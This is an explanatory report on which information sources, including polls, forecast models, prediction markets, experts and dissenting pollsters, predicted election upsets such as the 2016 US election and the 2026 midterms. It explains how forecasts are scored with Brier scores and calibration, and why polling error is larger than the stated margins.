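# Which information sources predicted election upsets better than polls and experts

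## What an election upset is and how to score those who foresaw it

Pollsters, statisticians, journalists, traders and campaign workers all forecast who will win elections and by how much. Most of the time they roughly agree and the favourite wins. An upset is a result to which the prevailing forecasts gave a low probability just before the vote.

There is no agreed probability below which a win counts as an upset. The best-documented upset is Donald Trump's defeat of Hillary Clinton in the 2016 United States presidential election, into which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned an inquiry. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the eve of the vote, published estimates of Clinton's chance of winning were around 90 percent and ranged from 71 to over 99 percent. Trump's win was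 therefore a mild surprise by the lowest estimate, which gave him a chance of about 29 percent, and close to impossible by the highest, which gave him less than 1 percent.

### Three ways to be surprised

An upset can follow from a large polling error, a small polling error in a close race, or sound polls that people read with too much confidence. These cases call for different remedies. If the polls are badly wrong, a reader needs another source that doesn't share their error. If the race is nearly tied, probably no source can reliably name the winner, and the most anyone can offer is a probability near one half. If the polls are sound, readers can correct their overconfidence without a new source.

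The American upset of 2016 came mostly from a small polling error in a close race. National polls had Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. Kennedy and colleagues found that those polls missed the margin by an average of 2.2 points, half the average error since 1936. But Americans choose a president through the Electoral College, in which nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to its winner. Trump won there by 306 to 232 because he carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

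The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016), in *Explanations for that shocking 2% shift*, put the polling error at about two points, since Trump had 48 percent of the two-party vote in the polls and seemed to have finished near 50. Trump's national share fell to about 49 percent as the remaining ballots were counted, but two points is about right, or a little low, for the three states that decided the election. Polls understated his margin by 3.5 points in Michigan, between four and five in Pennsylvania and 6.5 in Wisconsin. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so those errors equal roughly two or three points of vote share.

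The favourite can still win despite a much larger polling error. In 2020 the national polls missed the margin by 4.5 points on average, the worst error in 40 years (AAPOR, 2022), but Joe Biden, the favourite, still won. Before the November 2026 midterms, late polls had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, while the count was heading for a lead of about 14 (Morris, 2026). Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, noted the day after the election that this was a bigger miss than in 2016. Even so, the polls had correctly pointed to a Democratic wave. They were wrong about the winner in some statewide races. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists the Texas governorship and a South Carolina Senate seat, where the Republican led the final polling average but the Democrat won.

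Many people also over-read the polls in 2016. Tom Bevan (2017), publisher of the poll-averaging site RealClearPolitics, points out that its final map had Clinton winning by 272 electoral votes to 266, so Trump needed to flip only one state. Yet David Plouffe, who had helped run Barack Obama's campaigns, gave Clinton a "100 percent chance". Bevan publishes poll averages and has an obvious reason to blame the pundits, but Kennedy and colleagues also describe the state polls as putting Trump one state short on average. Part of the false confidence came from how many polls agreed. In Chamberlain's interview *How could so many be so wrong predicting the presidential election?*, the political scientist Brian Gaines counted 14 national polls taken entirely in November, 13 of which had Clinton ahead. If pollsters all miss the same kind of voter, their 13 polls are closer to one independent piece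 of evidence than to 13. Averaging doesn't remove this kind of shared error, where several sources are wrong in the same direction.

### The sources and the test elections

A person deciding what to believe before a vote can turn to eight kinds of source.

- Ordinary polls rest on the own-intention question: whom will you vote for? The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample resembles the expected electorate.
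- An expectation question asks who the respondent thinks will win. The answer can take in whatever the respondent has noticed about other people.
- A social-circle question asks what share of the respondent's own contacts will vote for each candidate. It reaches, at second hand, people who would never pick up the phone to a pollster.
- On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract worth a dollar on that event sells for 30 cents, one can read the price as a 30 percent chance.
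- A forecast model is a statistical procedure that turns polls and other data into a probability or a vote share. Some models lean on fundamentals, which are conditions other than polls that tend to go with election results, such as economic growth and time in office.
- Experts include academics, reporters and campaign professionals, who judge from knowledge and experience. Many of them never attach a number to the judgement.
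- Superforecasters are people whom an organiser has selected for a measured record of accurate probability forecasts. They put numbers on everything, which makes them easy to score.
- Local signals are informal observations from one place or group, such as yard signs, canvass reports or crowd sizes. Anyone can collect them, and nobody knows quite what they represent.

This report tests the information sources on nine votes. For the autumn 2026 votes, the Serbian figures come from Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026) and Džihić (2026), in *The 2026 Parliamentary Elections in Serbia*. The Brazilian figures come from Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). The American figures come from Miller (2026), in *Balance of power latest*, and Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters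 in GOP midterms bloodbath*.

| Vote | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British general election | 7 May 2015 | Conservatives won an outright majority |
| Brexit referendum | 23 June 2016 | Leave won, 51.9% to 48.1% |
| US presidential election | 8 November 2016 | Trump won, 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| British general election | 8 June 2017 | Conservatives lost their majority, remained the largest party |
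| Australian federal election | 18 May 2019 | The governing Liberal–National Coalition won again |
| US presidential election | 5 November 2024 | Trump won, 312 electoral votes to 226 |
| Serbian parliamentary election | 25 October 2026 | Student List won 53.01% of the vote and 140 of 250 seats; President Vučić's list won 103 |
| Brazilian presidential runoff | 25 October 2026 | Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro, 51.79% to 48.21% |
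| US midterm elections | 3 November 2026 | Democrats won both chambers, the Senate by 56 to 44 |

Not all of these elections were upsets. The main forecast models gave near-even odds for the 2024 American race, and the Democrats were favourites in the 2026 House vote. The test should include such elections so that it also counts predictions of upsets that didn't happen.

### Measuring a vote-share forecast

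A numerical forecast of the vote is naturally scored by its distance from the result. Pollsters usually measure this on the margin between the candidates. If a poll has Clinton ahead by 1 point and she wins by 3, the absolute error is 2 points. The signed error also records direction, so if overstating Clinton counts as positive, it is −2. The average absolute error across many polls shows how far off they typically were. When signed errors are averaged, misses in opposite directions cancel, leaving the error the polls shared. Kennedy and colleagues found that the 2016 state polls missed the margin by 5.1 points on average in absolute terms and overstated Clinton's margin by 3.0 points on average, so a good part of the error was shared.

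Stevenson applied the absolute measure to five pollsters in the six Senate races of 2026 that the Cook Political Report, a newsletter of expert ratings, had classed as toss-ups. The average miss ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson. Emerson's figure covers only four of the six races, so the comparison is a little rough. Every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrat.

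A forecast can pick the right winner and still miss the vote share by more than the polls did, so whether it ranks above them depends on which measure is used. The political scientist Helmut Norpoth forecast a Trump victory very early in 2016, but an analysis from the Center for Politics found that his forecast was substantially less accurate on vote share than the final RealClearPolitics polling average.

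### The Brier score, worked on 2016

Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different measure, the Brier score. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Squaring the errors encourages honest forecasts, because forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by giving the true probability. Suppose an underdog's real chance is 30 percent. Over many such contests, a forecaster who says 30 percent will average 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. One who rounds the underdog down to 10 percent will average 0.25, as will one who hedges at 50 percent.

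The table applies the score to the final 2016 forecasts. Most of the chances come from BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016). The decimal for FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting site, comes from Mic's *2016 election forecasters*, and the 15 percent comes from the archived election-day page of The New York Times (2016). Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) reported on election day that the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, had Clinton at over 99 percent; the table uses 99. PredictWise drew on betting markets, and PollSavvy was made by a 16-year-old and his statistics teacher.

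| Forecast | Trump's chance | Brier score | Score had Clinton won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 28.6% | 0.510 | 0.082 |
| PollSavvy | 18% | 0.672 | 0.032 |
| The New York Times | 15% | 0.723 | 0.023 |
| PredictWise | 11% | 0.792 | 0.012 |
| Slate | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Huffington Post | 1.7% | 0.966 | 0.0003 |
| Princeton | 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 |

FiveThirtyEight scored best of the real forecasts, and a schoolboy scored better than the New York Times. But a coin toss would have beaten them all, and a supporter who was certain of Trump for no reason would have scored a perfect zero. The last column shows that if Clinton had won, the order of the forecasts would have been exactly reversed, with Princeton first and FiveThirtyEight last among the forecasters. That would have happened if about 39,000 voters in three states had changed sides.

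For a single event, the Brier score only ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome. Judging whether 28.6 percent was a good forecast requires measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of all the events a forecaster puts at 20 percent, about one in five should happen. Researchers usually check this by sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and plotting how often the candidates in each bin won. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) does this for presidential races from 2012 to 2020. One election adds only one forecast to one bin, which is too little to measure calibration. Good calibration isn't sufficient either, because a forecaster who always gives both parties 50 percent, in a country where they win about equally often, is well calibrated but gives no indication of who will win.

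### Why one election cannot rank the forecasters

The political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to rank election forecasters reliably in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. They compared a forecaster who names the winner 75 percent of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead and a 12.5 percent chance of being behind; otherwise they are level. The forecaster has a 95 percent chance of leading only after 24 elections, or 96 years. Separating two good forecasters takes far longer. If the favourite's true chance of winning is always 89 percent, a forecaster who says 89 percent needs 2,588 years to move reliably ahead of one who says 85 percent.

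It is tempting to reply that a presidential election is really fifty-odd elections, one per state. BuzzFeed News did score the states, and FiveThirtyEight again came first. (Wang, whose 99 percent looks so bad above, named more state winners correctly than anyone else.) The trouble is that the states go wrong together. Grimmer and colleagues show this with a simplified formula for how uncertain a forecaster's measured accuracy remains after *T* elections in *N* states, where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result and ρ the correlation between results in the same year:

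variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If ρ were 0.2, for example, fifty states would carry about as much information as 4.6 independent contests, and no number of states would carry more than five independent contests do.

Gelman replies in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that scoring only who won makes the problem look worse than it is. Forecasters also predict margins, and a method that predicted the lopsided results of 1984 and 1996 clearly did better than a coin flip. This seems right, and it answers the charge that forecasting can't be distinguished from guessing, but it doesn't justify ranking the forecasters. Gelman, who has worked on The Economist's model and would have some reason to want a ranking, agrees that the record can rule out the 99 percent forecasts of 2016 but can't show which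 of the reasonable ones is best.

Trump's win was about 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under a 1 percent forecast, which is real evidence even from one event. It was not quite twice as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the New York Times's, which is hardly evidence at all. The models also used much the same polls, so much of their 2016 ranking reflects each forecaster's guess about shared polling error. Wang wrote afterwards, on the Princeton Election Consortium's site, that his model differed from the others mainly in its allowance for this error. He had set it too low, and at the time it had seemed a minor parameter.

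### Luck, and what a fair comparison requires

The same caution applies, more strongly, to individuals who correctly predicted an upset. If 1,000 people guess the winners of five evenly matched contests by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right (1,000 × (1/2)⁵). The press will interview those 31 and ignore the other 969.

Even if some people in the crowd have real skill, most perfect records can still come from luck. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 can call such contests correctly 80 percent of the time and the other 980 toss coins. About 7 of the skilled and 31 of the coin-tossers get all five right, so more than four in five perfect records are still luck. Long winning streaks by prediction formulas may also be luck, since people have tried a great many formulas. People also remember selectively. Bevan writes that almost everyone he met in 2016 had an anecdote that foreshadowed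 the result, but those whose anecdotes had pointed to Clinton presumably stopped telling them.

Sources should be compared under the same conditions, starting with the date. Quanta Magazine noted that FiveThirtyEight put Clinton's chance of winning in the mid to high 60s throughout the Monday before the vote and in the low 70s on the Tuesday. At 66 percent, the site would have scored 0.44 rather than 0.51 (lower is better), so its forecast got worse on the last day. Reported figures can also differ for the same model. BuzzFeed News lists the Daily Kos forecast at 8 percent for Trump, while its builder, Drew Linzer, gives the final figure as about 12 percent in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016).

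The forecasts being compared must also be about the same outcome. In the 2016 US election, Hillary Clinton won more votes but Donald Trump became president. In Brazil, Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round on 4 October 2026 by about 47 percent to 45 and lost the runoff three weeks later, so a forecaster could be right about one round and wrong about the other.

And the field has to be complete. Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016) concluded that crowds had done slightly better than models that year. The best scores belonged to Good Judgment Open, which pools the forecasts of volunteers, at 0.56, and to the prediction market Hypermind at 0.61. Those correspond to chances for Trump of about 25 and 22 percent. But FiveThirtyEight had not supplied the state-by-state predictions that the comparison required, and so was missing from it. Put its 0.51 back in and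 a model leads. (Both people who ran the comparison had earlier worked on the project from which Good Judgment Open grew.)

To be scored, a forecast must also be on record before the vote and give a numerical probability. "Trump could win" can't be scored because it is consistent with either result. Plouffe's forecast of a 100 percent chance for Clinton gets a score of 1, the worst possible.

Finally, the score has to count false alarms, because a source can predict most upsets and still be wrong most times it warns of one. If 10 of 100 elections were upsets, a source might have warned of 8 of them but also warned of an upset in 30 of the 90 elections that the favourite won. Only 8 of its 38 warnings would have been right, so we should expect its next warning to be right about one time in five.

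## Judging how wrong the polls could be

Most other election forecasts start from the polls. Models average them, and traders and experts read them, so polling errors tend to spread to these forecasts. Anyone who wants to know whether an underdog could win needs some idea of how far off the polls could be, and that depends on how pollsters conduct them.

### From a sample to a published lead

Pollsters ask a sample of people how they will vote, by phone, by text message or through an online panel. A perfectly random sample would differ from the electorate only by chance, but real samples differ more, mainly because so few people answer. Strength In Numbers (2026), the newsletter of the pollster G. Elliott Morris, reports that response rates to the Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018. Researchers at the survey firm Verasight now put the rate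 at 1.6 to 3.4 percent even for the most rigorous surveys.

The pollster then weights the answers. If graduates make up 50 percent of the sample but only 40 percent of the electorate, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. Pollsters usually weight on traits such as age, sex, race and education. Many now weight on politics too, so that the share of respondents who say they voted for Trump last time matches his actual share. These choices affect the result. When Morris weighted the same interviews from May to July 2026 to party affiliation in four defensible ways, the Democrats' lead came out at 7.1, 7.9, 8.7 or 9.2 points.

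Many people who answer a poll won't vote, so the pollster next applies a likely-voter filter, which drops or discounts people who seem unlikely to vote, based on what they say or on official records of whether they voted before. The pollster calculates the published lead from the remaining responses. Aggregators such as Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newer site, then average the leads from many polls.

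### Where the errors come in

Non-response distorts a poll most when it depends on which candidate people support. Suppose candidates A and B are tied, and 2 percent of A's supporters answer the pollster but only 1.8 percent of B's do. A's supporters will make up 52.6 percent of the sample, a lead of more than 5 points. Interviewing ten times as many people won't shrink that lead. Weighting will shrink it only if B's reluctant supporters differ from the rest in some trait that the pollster weights on.

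In 2020, the American National Election Study, an academic survey with a response rate of 36.7 percent, had Biden ahead by 11.2 points in a race he won by 4.5. According to Strength In Numbers, the study's team later found that Trump supporters were less likely to answer, even after adjusting for demographics and geography.

The likely-voter filter is a forecast, since nobody knows beforehand who will vote. If a party's supporters who rarely vote turn out in unusually large numbers, a filter based on past turnout will have excluded many of them.

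Some voters also decide after pollsters finish interviewing. In August 2026, two polls had Francesca Hong about 20 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but David Crowley narrowly beat her. Axios' *Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin. Here's why* (2026) attributes the miss to timing, because surveys a week before the vote showed only a hint of Crowley's rise. In the Washington Examiner's *Why the polls got it so wrong in two major Democratic primaries*, the pollster Charles Franklin says many moderate and older voters hadn't chosen yet.

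This explanation is convenient for pollsters because it means the poll was right when they took it. It probably explains only part of the error in Wisconsin. When Morris reweighted one pollster's interviews to resemble the people who vote in August primaries, the error fell from about 24 points to about 10.

Late decisions seem to matter less in general elections. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) found that polls taken a month before American state elections were about as accurate as polls taken a week before. The 2016 presidential race, which had unusually many undecided voters, was a partial exception. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of that year's extra polling bias to those voters.

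Finally, pollsters look at one another's numbers. A firm whose result differs from the others may revisit its assumptions or not publish the poll, a habit known as herding. Just before the British election of 2015, Survation finished a telephone poll that had the Conservatives 6 points ahead. Other polls showed a tie, so Survation thought the result was a fluke and didn't publish it. The Conservatives won by between 6 and 7 points.

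Herding also makes the polls look more certain than they are. Before the 2019 Australian election, the last polls from five firms all gave Labor between 51 and 52 percent after counting voters' second preferences, but the Coalition won with 51.5 percent. With random samples of 1,500 people each, the five results would usually have spread over about three points by chance alone.

### Why the stated margin of error is too small

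A published margin of error normally covers only sampling error, the chance variation that would affect even a perfectly random sample. For a poll of 800 people, the margin is about ±3.5 points on one candidate's share, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a two-way race, every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the margin on the lead is twice as large, about ±7 points.

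Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was about 3.5 points on a candidate's share, about twice what most stated margins of error imply.

| Office | Typical error expected from sampling alone | Actual typical error | How often the 95% interval contained the result |
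|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% |
| President (by state) | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% |

Doubling the stated margin is therefore a handy correction, but it can mislead when the sample is large. A reader commenting on the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) objected that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, and Gelman, one of the researchers behind the factor of two, agreed that it shouldn't be a general rule. A poll of 20,000 people has a stated margin of about 0.7 points, but bias could still put its result off by more than the doubled margin of 1.4.

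Some of the extra error varies between polls of the same race, and averaging removes much of it, but the rest is shared. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that this shared error averaged 2.1 percentage points of vote share in Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. The error in the lead is twice as large. They suggest this happens because pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people, use similar likely-voter filters and correct for non-response in similar ways.

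Those habits are common to many states, which is why polls tend to err in the same direction across the country. In 2016 many state pollsters interviewed too many graduates, who leaned towards Clinton, and didn't correct for this by weighting on education, so they overstated her support in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. A surge in turnout among one kind of voter will also cause polling errors wherever such voters live. Within states, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the polling errors for different offices.

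### Turning a lead into a probability

A reader can turn a polling lead into a rough probability by assuming that the polling error follows a bell curve centred on zero. Take a lead of 3 points and an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The trailing candidate wins if the error exceeds 3 points in the right direction, which is 3/5 = 0.6 standard deviations. A bell curve has about 27 percent of its area beyond that point on one side, so the trailing candidate has about a 27 percent chance. In symbols, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution (NORM.S.DIST in a spreadsheet):

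chance of an upset = Φ(−lead / standard deviation)

Five points is a reasonable standard deviation for the error in a candidate's lead in a state polling average. In Senate races, the polls' shared error averages 2.1 points on a candidate's vote share. If errors follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 points on the vote share and a little over 5 on the lead.

| Polling lead | Upset chance, standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 7 |
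|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37% | 42% | 44% |
| 3 points | 16% | 27% | 33% |
| 5 points | 5% | 16% | 24% |
| 9 points | 0.1% | 4% | 10% |

The polls' stated margins of error would give a very different answer. Averaging ten polls of 800 people reduces the sampling error on the lead to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a candidate trailing by 3 points would have less than a half-percent chance of winning. Forecasts that give a candidate a 99 percent chance come from calculations like this one, which leave out most of the error that polls share.

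Ignoring the correlation between states' polling errors has a similar effect. Suppose an underdog trails by 3 points in each of three states, has a 27 percent chance in each, and needs to win all three. The chance of doing so would be about 2 percent (0.27³) if the errors were independent and 27 percent if they were identical. The actual chance is somewhere between the two. Trump needed a similar combination of wins in 2016.

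The standard deviation has to fit the type of contest. According to Strength In Numbers, polls of Senate and governor primaries missed the margin by 13 points on average from 2014 to 2024. That implies a standard deviation of about 16 points, so even a 20-point lead like Hong's leaves the trailing candidate roughly an 11 percent chance of winning.

Professional forecasters disagree about how much polling error to allow for. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final forecasts of the Democrats' chances of taking the Senate. They ranged from about 50 percent at The Economist to 82 percent at Silver Bulletin, with prediction markets at about 76 percent, although everyone could see the same polls.

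### The 2026 midterms

The American midterms of November 2026 are a good test case because the polls were wrong by a lot, nearly always in the same direction. The main national measure is the generic ballot, which asks people which party they will support for the House of Representatives. Democrats led it by about 9 points in late polls. *Republicans Are Lucky 2026 Wasn't 2028* (RealClearPolitics, 2026) put their actual margin at nearly 14 points as of 22 November.

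Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, also checked races with at least 95 percent of votes counted. Across these races and the generic ballot, Democrats beat their polling averages by a mean of 3.5 points. The usual miss since 1998 is about 2.8 points in either direction. The mean was almost the same in races for the Senate (3.3), House (3.3) and governor (3.2). Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, and by about 9 points or more in Georgia, Texas and North Carolina.

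The same shared error mattered more in close races. Stevenson reports that the Republican in the Texas governor's race led the final polling average by 2.3 points and lost by 7.1. If the average's error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the Democrat should have had a 32 percent chance of winning.

Morris ranks the 2026 polling miss as the fourth-largest in the data, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. In the podcast *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, Morris and Nir (2026) reject the claim that it was the worst ever. Political Wire's *The Polls Missed the Blue Tsunami* (2026) quotes the harsher view of Lakshya Jain, also a pollster, who relies on data from the political scientist Matt Grossmann and says the miss was larger than in 2016 and rivalled that of 2020.

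Much of the disagreement about 2016 probably comes from what each analyst counts. The 2016 polls were good nationally but poor in the states. Jain's first analysis, which Rothschild of Axios reported the day after the vote, compared the final national average of 8.9 points with an expected result of 13. On that measure, the polls were plainly worse in 2026 than in 2016. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, also uses the national vote and calls the gap the largest of the century. Morris's average consists mostly of individual races, where the 2016 polls did badly, so 2016 comes out worse. Morris's comparison seems more useful for calling a Senate seat.

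The analysts also disagree about the cause. Morris blames the likely-voter filters, based on a test of his own poll. He had weighted it so that respondents' recalled votes matched Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris voters outnumbered Trump voters by 5.2 points, and a large survey of people who did vote found a gap of about 5 points. These "definite" voters favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points in September and October, close to the eventual result, but the final lead Morris published was 12 points. The pollster seems to have reached the right people and then discounted some of them. Across the industry, the turnout models that relied most on whether people had voted before seem to have done worst.

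A pollster has an obvious reason to prefer the finding that the samples were sound, and Morris tested only one poll this way. He concedes that the test would miss non-response among Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. But that explanation looks weak, because his final poll found slightly too many switchers, 9 percent of Trump's voters compared with 7 percent in the survey of actual voters.

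Peter Kellner, a former president of the polling firm YouGov, points to particular groups of voters instead. The New York Times's analysis of 25,000 voters gave the Democrats a 41-point lead among people under 30, while the polls that published an age breakdown showed a lead of around 20. The polls also put the Democrats about 65 points ahead among black voters, compared with 80 in the analysis. Kellner suspects that pollsters recruit the wrong mix of young people. This could partly be the same problem Morris describes, since a filter that drops people without a voting record will drop many young people.

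### Predicting the direction of the miss

Polls understated Trump's support in three consecutive presidential elections, most badly in 2020. In 2024, FiveThirtyEight's final figure had Harris ahead by 1.2 points nationally and The Washington Post's average had her ahead by 2, according to Semafor's *How did US election polling get it wrong again?* (2024). Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, so the polls missed by about 3 points.

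Many people expected the polls to miss in the same way again. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes an article in which Marc Novicoff of The Atlantic describes Democrats looking at excellent polls and bracing for disappointment. A reader who corrected the 2026 generic ballot by 3 points, to match the last miss, would have expected a Democratic lead of 6 points and been wrong by 8.

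Three misses in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting bias. If each miss were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would match one time in four. Morris's longer record is more suggestive. By his count, 2026 was the first year since 2012 that the polls understated the Democrats overall. They had overstated the Democrats in the six election years between, and six misses in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

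The polls probably did lean, then, but pollsters had noticed it too and were trying to correct it. By 2024, nearly 70 percent of national polls weighted on party affiliation or past vote, according to a Pew analysis that Rothschild cites. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that the Center added past vote to its weighting in June 2025, partly because the polls had understated Trump's support again.

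That correction can go wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 respondents voted for Trump, but 5 of them now regret it and say they didn't. The pollster sees 45 Trump voters and weights them up to 50. Those 45 are the loyal ones, so the poll comes out too Republican. Before the midterms, Nuttycombe and Foley estimated in *Total Recall Bias* that a typical generic poll was understating the Democrats by 1 to 2 points for this reason. If they were right, this bias explains a good part of the 5-point miss but not most of it.

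In *After the Dem Sweep*, an earlier interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Morris says the polls of the 2025 governors' races missed by about 2 points in Virginia and 6 or 7 in New Jersey, underestimating the Democrat both times. Morris already suspected that weighting to the 2024 electorate was the cause.

Three weeks before the midterms, however, Crilly (2026) reported in *Why angry ex-Trumpers could be skewing midterm polls* that some other pollsters thought disenchanted Trump voters were over-represented in their samples, so the forecast Democratic wave might be exaggerated. Both views were plausible at the time. Something similar had happened in Britain, where the polls understated Conservative support in 2015, several firms changed their turnout models, and most of the final polls of 2017 overstated the party's support.

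Widening the range of error in both directions is usually safer than shifting the lead towards whichever party the polls last understated. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polling errors from 1998 to 2014 averaged roughly zero. Pollsters also keep correcting their last mistake, so its direction is a poor guide to the next one.

### Trusting the poll that disagrees

After an upset, people often find one poll that differed from the rest and conclude that they should have trusted it. The natural test is whether that poll, or its method, was accurate again in the next election.

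| Dissenting poll | Its forecast | Result | At the next comparable election |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC/Los Angeles Times, US 2016 | Trump ahead by 3 nationally | Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 | 2020: double-digit Biden lead; Biden won by 4.5 |
| Online polls, Brexit 2016 | Mostly close, some with Leave ahead | Leave won by 3.8 | 2017: most overstated the Conservative lead |
| YouGov's constituency model, Britain 2017 | 302 Conservative seats, no majority | 317 seats, no majority | 2019: 339 seats forecast; 365 won |
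| Ann Selzer's Iowa poll, 2016 and 2020 | Trump ahead by 7 both times | Trump won by 9 and 8 | 2024: Harris ahead by 3; Trump won by 13 |
| AtlasIntel, US 2024 | Trump ahead by about 1 nationally | Trump won by about 1.5 | 2026: Democrats ahead by 14.1; result about 14 |

The USC/Los Angeles Times poll is famous for showing Trump ahead throughout much of the 2016 campaign. It followed a panel of some 3,000 people and asked each for the percentage chance that they would vote for each candidate. But it was a national poll, and Trump lost the national vote. It missed the margin by more than 5 points, over twice the error of the average national poll. Four years later it missed by more than 5 points again, this time in favour of the Democrat.

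Online and telephone polls clearly disagreed before the Brexit referendum. In May 2016, ICM polled by both methods and found Remain 8 points ahead by telephone but Leave 4 points ahead online. The online result was much closer to the truth. But trusting online polls wouldn't have settled who was ahead by the end of the campaign. Two of the final online polls had Leave narrowly ahead, while another, from Populus, had Remain ahead by 10 points and was among the least accurate of all the final polls. In the 2017 general election, most online polls overstated the Conservatives' lead. The most accurate of the ordinary final polls was Survation's telephone poll, which had the Conservatives 1 point ahead, compared with an actual lead of about 2.5 points.

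YouGov's 2017 constituency model has held up better. YouGov used a very large online sample to estimate how people would vote based on characteristics such as age, education and past vote, then applied those estimates to the mix of people in each constituency. This gives a forecast for every seat, even where the pollster has interviewed only a few dozen people. In 2017 the model showed the Conservatives losing their majority, when most commentators expected them to increase it. In 2019 it correctly forecast a Conservative majority, but put it at 28 seats when it was actually 80. YouGov's ordinary poll in 2017 had the Conservatives 7 points ahead, so trusting YouGov in general wouldn't have helped.

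Selzer's record is the clearest warning against trusting a pollster's outliers because earlier ones were right. Few American pollsters had a better reputation, and she earned much of hers in years such as 2016 and 2020, when her results differed from other polls and proved right. In 2024 her final Iowa poll was again far from the rest, and it missed by 16 points.

AtlasIntel has the strongest record of the group. FiveThirtyEight ranked it the most accurate pollster of 2020, and Silver ranked it first for 2024 (Plummer, 2025, *GOP gets midterm warning from most accurate pollster*). According to *AtlasIntel polls*, a page on the aggregator AllPollsUSA, its final House poll of 2022 was within 0.2 points of both parties' shares. In 2026, it had the Democrats 5 points further ahead than the average and was nearly exact. Its polls were more favourable than others to Trump in 2024 and to the Democrats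 in 2026, so a fixed partisan lean can't explain its success.

Luck could explain some of AtlasIntel's success. If 20 equally good pollsters compete, one must come first, and that one has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first again next time. AtlasIntel also produced the 2026 ranking that put it first. In the six toss-up Senate races that Stevenson examined, it came second to the New York Times/Siena poll, with an average miss of 2.42 points. Its Texas poll missed the margin by 6.2 points, despite a stated sampling error of 2 points. Still, its recruiting method is a plausible reason for its success. Kellner writes that it recruits people through an online equivalent of dialling random telephone numbers, while other firms build panels, and that it got the under-30s about right.

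Even this record was hard to use beforehand. On the morning of the vote, *Democrats lead all Senate races surveyed by 'most accurate pollster'* (Stevenson, 2026) reported AtlasIntel's final Senate polls, including a 14.9-point Democratic lead in North Carolina. In *The tortured pollsters department*, Garcia (2026), who was covering that race, recalls discarding the poll because of the firm's "uneven record". The Democrat won by 19.5 points. Published grades did not help much either. The site VoteHub gave AtlasIntel a B and InsiderAdvantage an A, but InsiderAdvantage had the wrong leader in two of its four toss-up races.

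A pollster's openness about its methods and data may be a better guide to its accuracy than whether it disagrees with the consensus. Strength In Numbers cites a study of the 2024 presidential polls in which those using online and other non-random samples missed the margin by 4.1 points on average, compared with 3.3 for those using random samples. Among the non-random polls, those from firms that disclosed their methods or archived their data missed by 2.3 points, the smallest average error of any group.

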